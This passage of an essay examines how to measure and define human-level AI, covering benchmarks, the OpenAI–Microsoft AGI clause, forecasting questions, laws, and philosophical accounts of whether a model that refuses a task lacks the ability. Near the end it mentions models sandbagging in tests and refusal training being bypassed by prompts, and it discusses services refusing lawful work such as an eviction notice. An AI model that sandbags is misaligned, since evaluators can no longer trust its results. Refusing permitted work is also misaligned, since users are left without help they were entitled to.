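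Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour and $30 per project. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a second agent that criticised drafts, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. But better conditions don't explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.5 also had more time and software than the first agents and reached only about 4%.

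Human evaluators catch flaws that automated ones miss. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that should have been behind it was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older systems. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found.

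The projects are not a random sample of remote work. Evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser, so the set leans towards visual and audio work and leaves out back-end programming. It also leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham compare the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

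| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts devised them | Experts devised them and made them hard for models | Past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
| Test of success | Experts rate it equal to or better than the human's work | An AI checks it against a list of requirements | Evaluators judge it acceptable and at least as good as the human's work |
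| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

By July the best RLI score was 15.8%, still far below GDPval's 74%. Differences in task length don't seem to explain the gap, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and its scores are also well below GDPval's.

### How long a task can a machine complete?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks. METR plots the model's success rate against the human time, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a falling S-shaped curve. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them in twenty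 minutes.

METR also gives horizons for 80% success, and these are much shorter. With this type of curve, the odds of success on a task are

(h/t)^k,

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how steeply success falls. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). If h is eight hours and k is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours. For 99% success, at odds of 99 to 1, the horizon is about five minutes. With a flatter curve, where k is 0.5, even the 80% horizon shrinks to 30 minutes. An eight-hour model and a model you can rely on for half an hour may therefore be the same model.

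METR's 50% horizons run from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, it needs enough tasks that the model usually completes and enough that it usually fails. When a model completes nearly all of them, a few more successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours.

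The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2023 to include time in the definition. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-month AGI, for example, has to beat what most experts can do in a month. This makes human-level AI a matter of degree. But Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and METR's tasks come mainly from software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't make a model a 16-hour AGI.

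Outside software development, evidence conflicts on whether machines do worse on longer tasks. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people up to two hours, and steadily worse on longer ones. On the RLI, success stayed level or rose slightly with human time, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons fit its data poorly. Models still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

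Human time is probably a decent guide to how hard a task is for a machine in programming but a poor one in illustration, because the hours measure different things. Brand and Burnham looked at the RLI's public examples and found that multimedia projects take people a long time because they have many fiddly details. A machine may get through those details quickly and still fail because it can't hear a wrong note. In a long piece of software, each decision constrains later ones, so an early mistake has more chances to spoil the result.

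### Credit for unfinished work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can carry out tasks by operating a computer. When it launched in June 2026, the reported rate of full completion was 20.6%. That September, OpenAI claimed a new standard in computer and browser use in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. AGI Society reports that OpenAI gave Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 as 72.6%.

OpenAI's figure of 72.6% is more than three times the launch figure, but it includes partial credit, while the launch figure counts only finished tasks. A system that reaches seven of ten checkpoints on every task would score 70% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. The completion rate behind OpenAI's figure could be anything from zero to 72.6%, so the two figures can't show how much computer use improved over the summer.

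Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives both kinds of figure for the same 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes. GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 42.6% but a "score" of 73.1%, which presumably includes partial credit. The highest pass rate on the list is 45.9%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's own figure for Astra on Agents' Last Exam is 59.3%, so readers also have to check the version and scoring rule before comparing these numbers.

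Which figure matters depends on the work. A client can easily add a missing column to a spreadsheet, but a tax return that is 90% complete is no use to them on the day it's due. People deliver unfinished work too, so a fair comparison would score their work by the same rule.

### Working out what the client wants

GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find figures in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the answer. GPT-5 did worse on these, and mainly struggled to work out the missing context.

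APEX-Agents makes context difficult in the opposite way, by requiring the model to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. Brand and Burnham think this probably makes the tasks more realistic. The clutter may also help explain why scores were lower than on GDPval even though the tasks were shorter. But the tasks were also deliberately designed to be hard for models, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the clutter.

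RLI briefs are self-contained, which is closer to how freelancers normally work. All three benchmarks still omit the conversation in which a client and a worker settle what the job is. This could help a machine that would have misunderstood its manager, because it gets a clear brief instead, or hurt one that would have asked a good question.

Brand and Burnham expect that people would still work in these professions even if AI scored almost perfectly on the test, but would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. This seems right for jobs where much of the work is finding out what to do. It is less convincing for a freelancer who sells single logos, because the project in the test is close to the whole job.

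### Reliability over a whole job

An employee does many assignments, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. If a month's bookkeeping has 20 steps and a machine does each correctly 95% of the time, its chance of finishing the month without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A machine that checks its own work would do better, while one that misunderstands the company's accounts could make the same mistake every time.

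People make mistakes as well, so the machine only has to match their record. GDPval shows how hard that is to judge. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons with professionals' work, and experts rated roughly 3% of those losses catastrophic, or about one in 55 of all assignments. An employer would probably dismiss a bookkeeper who made such serious mistakes that often. But the experts did not rate the professionals' work on the same scale, so we don't know how often a person with 14 years' experience does something equally bad.

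The remote-worker standard requires a longer trial. An employer could give the machine and several people the same job for a month, with the same manager and the same freedom to ask questions. Someone who doesn't know which results came from the machine would then compare them. The comparison would have to include the time the manager spent on corrections, since a worker who produces good work only under constant supervision hasn't taken over the job.

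## What happened when people wrote the threshold down?

People have used some definitions of human-level AI to settle practical matters, such as which products a company could sell, who would win a bet or which firms a law covered. The most money was at stake in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which left anything that counted as AGI outside the deal. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the wording through later announcements and points out that the phrase in OpenAI's charter about outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work" is too vague for a contract. Two lawyers could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it met that standard,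 because the charter doesn't explain how to count work. Fortune (2025) reported that before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. OpenAI also stood to gain from deciding that it had, because that would have ended Microsoft's rights to its newest technology.

The companies reportedly added a dollar figure to the threshold in 2023. In December 2024, the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to those documents, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

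A profit threshold has little to do with whether a system can match a person, though it looks easier to check than the charter's wording. A narrow system that only designs drugs would pass if it earned $10 billion a year for ten years, even though it could do no other work. A system that can do every office job might fail, because it might never earn much profit if five rivals sold equally good systems at close to cost. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profit, so the companies could still have argued about a forecast.

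In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who can revise it. A criterion that its author profits from is less suitable as a public standard, though it may still be correct. The panel was an improvement by these tests because OpenAI could no longer certify its own success. But the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it offered no check if the company chose not to make one. The companies also had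 not published the definition the panel would apply. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts would decide, but the public never learned the answer.

On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Dates and a cap on payments had replaced the threshold, and both are easy to verify without defining AGI.

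### September 2026: claims without a test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the new deal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted: "AGI has arrived." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a description of what evidence would be enough.

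Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. The newsletter notes that the September claim followed the April deal but says that this does not prove a motive. That caution is right, because the old contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI but, from October 2025, also subjected any declaration to review by outside experts. With the clause gone, Brockman could say that AGI had arrived without starting a formal review or a dispute with Microsoft. His statement is therefore weaker evidence than a declaration under the contract would have been, though it could still be true.

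People who disputed the claim used different definitions. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney used the company's own definitions, which she said exposed serious flaws in the claims. Walsh's standard is much stricter than the charter's, since a system that fails at a child's puzzle could still outperform people at most paid work.

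Others think AGI came years earlier. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who co-wrote a 2023 essay arguing that AGI was already here. He considers the first large language models general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, even though they did many badly. A pocket calculator is the opposite, superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, focuses instead on learning and says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

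Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. He meant this partly as a criticism, because he thinks the model lacks a creative spark. For a comparison with people, though, it is more useful to ask whether Astra can do everything Goertzel can do at a computer.

AGI Society responded to the claims by checking Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Some need a body, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Others concern creativity, such as the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. AGI Society found results for Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had tested the model directly on others.

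High scores do not fill this gap, because many benchmarks have no human standard. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Most adults would score close to zero on both, but an employer could not tell from either score whether Astra can run an office.

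### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasters had written down much more exact thresholds years before Astra. The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, opened one as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives four criteria. Another prediction site, Manifold, has a copy called *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the criteria of the harder question.

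| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences | 90% on average in a question set covering many subjects |
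| Solving problems | A score in the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer |
| Learning or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

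The ambiguous sentences are called Winograd schemas. In "The lamp wouldn't go in the crate because it was too wide", a reader needs common sense to see that "it" means the lamp.

Both questions also require a "unified" system. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game while playing. This rule excludes a bundle of specialised programs that each handle one criterion. Without this rule, a company could connect a chatbot to a chess engine and a tax program and count the abilities of all three.

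The rule that a single system must meet every criterion has made a difference. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, posted that models had met three of the four "weakly general" criteria, leaving only the Atari game. But according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the ambiguous sentences to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Because these results came from different models, they don't show that any one system met all three criteria. A newer model presumably could, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

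The rule is harder to apply to a modern harness. Suppose a language model writes a small program, trains it to play *Montezuma's Revenge* and reports accurately on its progress. The model would satisfy the examples in the question, because it could explain what was happening on the screen. A strict judge could still object that a specialised program had played the game. Under the question's terms, its author and two AI experts of his choice settle such disputes by majority vote.

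An unusual criterion can also keep a question open after systems are able to meet it. Few companies have a commercial reason to test a flagship model on a 1984 video game under these exact limits. Resolving the question requires either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. Brockman's remarks about an AGI era do not qualify, because he did not mention the criteria. The conversation standard has a different problem, because it refers to the Loebner Prize. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

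The "general" question also requires the system to build a model car, which is a larger obstacle for anyone interested in remote work. A system could do every job that people do through a screen and still fail because it could not control a robot well enough to build the car. In the question's conversation test, interrogators can easily expose the machine by asking for something that a commercial service will refuse to write but most people would write. The machine would then fail more because of its provider's policy than because of a lack of conversational skill.

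The wording of the "general" question also differs between copies. In Manifold's version, a system must score at least 75% on every subject in the question set as well as 90% on average. A copy from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. The question set has 57 subjects, so a system that scored 92% on 56 of them and zero on the last would average

(56 × 92 + 0) / 57 ≈ 90.4.

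It would pass under the wording of March 2026 and fail under Manifold's.

Both questions were still open in the latest copy of Metaculus, which appears to date from 26 October 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 23 September 2026. If the copy's date is right, that day had already passed, so they were allowing for a qualifying system that already existed. They could do so because the question resolves to the day the developers first described the system in public, even if the judges agree only later.

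Earlier copies show that the median date for weakly general AI moved later even as AI improved. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median of 19 April 2027 in August 2025 and 17 October 2027 two months later. In another copy of the Metaculus question list, from 20 June 2026, the median was 23 June 2028. Models improved a great deal over those ten months, so forecasters had probably become less sure that anyone would run the tests or agree on the result. Astra may partly explain the later return to 2027, but the copies don't include forecasters' reasons.

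### A bet on ten tasks

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticizing generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks and left out anything physical. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Who might be able to do it | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot |
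| | Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies |
| | Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language |
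| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar |
| | Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize |
| | Translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

The threshold is well above human level, since hardly any person could do eight of the ten tasks. A system that did all six of the tasks for ordinary adults and experts would still need to do two of the last four. Even the easier group is demanding, since few adults could write an obituary for the *New York Times*. Marcus and Brundage softened the proofs task after Daniel Litt raised concerns about it in a discussion with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the task. It now covers only proofs that rest on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that can be traced back to them with a limited amount of extra reading. The suggested test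 is still demanding because the system has to succeed on all 20 papers. A system that got each paper right 97% of the time would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time (0.97^20).

The terms handle missing evidence better than those of the Metaculus questions, because a system does not fail just because nobody has tried it on a task. The judges decide whether AI could do each task at modest cost, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Marcus and Brundage also relaxed the single-system rule. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task, much as a person would study screenplays before writing one. This gives the judges more freedom, which makes the verdict harder to predict from the text.

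Brundage offered odds of ten to one, $20,000 against $2,000. Someone who cared only about the money would offer those odds if the chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Both men have promised to donate their own stake to charity whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. Marcus adds that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds.

The bet is still running. OpenAI reports that Astra has done some work resembling the tasks, such as helping to turn a proof about fluid flow into a form that software can check. One such project would not satisfy the 20-paper test, and only the judges can rule that a task has been completed.

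Marcus brought up the ten tasks when he answered Huang in September 2026, after complaining that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like superintelligence, or intelligence well beyond the human level. It also points out that Marcus had helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult. The objection is fair if someone treats the ten tasks as a definition, but Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their agreement implies nothing about a system that manages six, which might still match a skilled remote worker who has never won a Pulitzer Prize.

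### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

Surveys do not need judges, because nobody has to certify that the event has happened, but their results still depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

High-level machine intelligence covers every task that human workers do, and full automation of labour covers every occupation. Both definitions concern what machines could do, regardless of whether employers would adopt them. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be about the same.

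Respondents may have imagined short, self-contained assignments when they read "task", and a whole career when they read "occupation". That would fit the evidence from remote work, where machines do better on single assignments than on complete projects. But "every task" should include long ones, such as running a dental practice for a year, so it is more likely that many people did not take "every" literally.

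Changing the question's wording moved the forecast by much more than the range between a 10% and a 50% chance under one wording. Aguilera Briones reports that the same survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. That is 20 years before the date for even odds, less than a third of the gap between the two questions. Readers can learn little from a headline that experts expect human-level AI in 2047, or in 2116, unless it includes the wording.

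### Laws that avoid the comparison with people

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model". The Act defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition includes no comparison with humans, so a model that is worse than people at everything could qualify if it performs enough different tasks competently.

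The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 add a rough test that uses the amount of computation in training. They treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common way to estimate the computation is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the line. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities that could pose "systemic risk", and its provider has further duties.

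Computation measures what went into a model, and better training methods can produce the same ability with less of it. The guidelines therefore treat 10^23 as only an indication, and they exclude a model above that threshold if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. A regulator has good reason to accept a rough measure, because a company can estimate its computation before training starts, whereas a month-long comparison with human workers would come after the model was finished. But a model's legal category is almost no guide to whether it is human-level.

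The US government has changed its term for artificial intelligence but kept the definition. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. In a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House says the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of current technology.

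For now, both terms have the same legal meaning. The definition, in section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2024), covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A federal report could therefore apply "superintelligence" to a program that recommends films, which no one would call human-level, although researchers normally use the term for systems far better than people.

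The order also gives the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a new definition of AI and to assess whether it should change or replace the current one. On 2 November, the law firm Arnold & Porter still described the proposal as something to watch for. Its *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that the order does not specify whether the public will see the proposal, and that only Congress can change the statute.

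## Does a model that refuses a task lack the ability to do it?

Refusals could make a machine fail the conversation test on Metaculus, and they also affect ordinary users. Suppose a landlord asks an AI service to draft a lawful eviction notice and the service declines. He has no notice, and he can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have written one.

Whether a model's refusal to do a task counts against a claim of human-level AI depends partly on what it means to be able to do something. Philosophers have argued about that for centuries, often because they wanted to know whether people have free will.

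### Abilities that go unused

A concert pianist in a hotel room with no piano has the general ability to play, because she learned to and has done so many times, but lacks the specific ability, because she isn't in a position to play now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains the distinction with a tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. A model is in much the same position when its harness has no tool for opening the file it needs.

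The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal make-up, from wide ones, which also depend on their surroundings. Two copies of the same model would have the same narrow abilities, but their wide abilities would differ if only one ran behind a strict safeguard classifier.

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis, on which a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. It gives the right answer in most everyday cases. If the hotel room had a piano, the pianist would play it if she tried, and a guest who had never had a lesson would not.

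The theory has trouble with a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it isn't true that she would succeed if she tried, yet she surely has the ability to make such putts. Romy Jaster's "success view" avoids this problem by requiring success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. On this view, a golfer who sinks 95 out of 100 such putts has the ability even if she missed one today.

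Keith Lehrer's example from 1968 is closer to a refusing model. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sweets when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional "if he chose to take one, he would" is true, but he is unable to take one because he can't bring himself to choose to. A model's training might likewise make it almost impossible for the model to attempt a task, even if the attempt would succeed.

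Similar problems arise for the powers of ordinary objects. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging won't break when struck, but it is still fragile, and philosophers say the packaging masks its fragility. They use the term "finking" for a different case, in which the glass would turn to steel just before the blow. A classifier that blocks a model's answers works like the packaging. A service that hands sensitive requests to a weaker model is more like the glass that turns to steel, because it replaces the capable model before that model can answer.

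Some philosophers therefore treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. On this view, an obstacle can hide an ability without removing it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the view shares some problems with the conditional analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randolph Clarke objects that if something would stop me from acting, and neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to me, then in an ordinary sense I can't act. The landlord would probably agree, since he has no control over the service's safeguards.

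### What it means for a model to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They count only the trained network as the model, and treat content filters, standing instructions and the wording of a prompt as background conditions.

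They define "trying" without assuming that a model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the phrasing changes. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer for 24 + 34, and the same answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If the prompt also told it to output 57 whatever the question, it would get the original sum right but still answer 57 for 24 + 34, so it was not adding.

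A stock refusal fails this test too. A service that refuses to calculate a dose of medicine gives the same reply for a 20-kilogram child and an 80-kilogram adult. An evaluator who marked that reply as a wrong calculation would confuse a refusal with an error.

To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would give it many versions of a task under several sets of conditions and discard every output that was not an attempt. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Suppose a model gets 100 tax questions, refuses 30 and answers 63 of the other 70 correctly. Its success rate of 63/70 = 90% on the questions it attempted is evidence of its capability, although a client would get correct answers to only 63% of the questions. This evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs. If the model refused 97 questions and got the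 other three right, a score of 100% would be very weak evidence.

Suppose a perfect filter catches every harmful answer before the user sees it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability, which the filter masks, but lacks the ability as deployed. To test what a model can do inside a commercial service, they would normally vary only the prompt, because users control nothing else. They also suggest treating anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. For customers, that would include the filter, because they can't remove it. The developer can switch the filter off, so it has reason to distinguish the model from the filter.

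Refusals can also come from the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment and blocking safeguards as separate protections. Developers commonly train refusals through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually makes a model try harmful tasks less often, without changing how well it does when it tries. They point out that this training changes the network much less than the earlier training did, that further training easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it.

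They acknowledge that perfect refusal training would be a problem for their account. If no prompt could get hate speech out of a model, we would want to say it had lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. The red sweets example raises the same difficulty. One repair is to require that some action leading to success be "practically available" to the model. For a text-only model, they measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. Ability then becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how improbable an output must be before the model counts as lacking the ability.

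Philosophers also disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing whose power it hides. According to *On Dispositional Masks*, Clarke and Simon Kittle think it can and Sungho Choi thinks it can't. If Choi is right, a model whose own training makes it refuse every time has presumably lost the ability, while a model behind an outside filter still has it, even though a user would see the same refusal from both.

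### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that can't all show what they know in the same way. Their usual remedy, which Firestone (2020) recommends in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, is to separate competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does). Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

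Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

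Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines fairly: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment, people looked at visual noise that image-recognition programs had confidently identified as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs could choose only from a fixed set of labels. When people had to choose from the same kind of labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance, so the limited choice of answers explained some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision.

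A tester could treat refusals the same way and hold the human worker to the model's list of forbidden topics. The comparison would then show whether the model or the worker does the permitted work better, but it would leave out everything on the list, which may include the work the client wanted.

Firestone wants to know how similar two minds are, and competence is the right thing to compare for that purpose. Clients care more about performance, which can fall short of competence. The puppet shows may prove that a baby knows about gravity, but the baby still can't be relied on to hold a full glass without spilling it.

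### Why developers test with safeguards off

A model that refuses to design a bridge may also be bad at designing bridges, so its refusal is not evidence that it could have done the task. To find out whether it could, evaluators use elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. They may write better prompts, add tools, allow more computation for each answer or train the model further. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out what a model can do. Their elicitation methods must also match both what potential misusers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model.

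Some evaluators report a "pass@5" score, which counts a task as done if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 score is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

Giving a model credit if any of five attempts succeeds suits a test of danger, because an attacker can often try five times and see which attempt worked. The same scoring would overstate how good the model is as an accountant, since a client with five different tax returns may have no way to tell which one is right.

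Refusals make it harder to test whether a model is dangerous. If a model declines every question about nuclear materials, the evaluator doesn't learn how well it could answer them, and someone may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal. For its earlier model o1, OpenAI therefore gave nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics an unreleased version that it had not trained to refuse. OpenAI used this version only to test the worst case.

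Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent" of a model's capabilities and separately judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way.

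Even a careful test can underestimate a model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, presumably because better methods may bring out more later. A model may also "sandbag", or perform very differently in a test than it would under real conditions. If so, OpenAI plans either to find a method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

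Elicitation can also create the ability it is supposed to reveal, because enough extra training could teach a model something new. Harding and Sharadin suggest comparing the computation used for the extra training with that used for the original training. If the extra training takes very little by comparison, the model probably had the ability already.

Results obtained with safeguards off describe what the model could do rather than what a user gets. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With "the right tools and access",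 it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

This claim is about what the model can do under favourable conditions, so a shopkeeper who wants her own website checked for flaws can't infer from it that the model will check it for her on a standard subscription.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Anyone who tests a machine through software must decide how to score its refusals. The table applies three possible rules to three cases. A doctor declines to prescribe a painkiller because it would harm the patient. A qualified adviser could recommend investments, but her bank forbids it. A model has the skill to draft good contracts, but its developer has trained it so that no ordinary request brings that skill out.

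| Case | Only ability counts | Only behaviour counts | A refusal counts if a competent professional would have done the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No penalty | Failure | No penalty |
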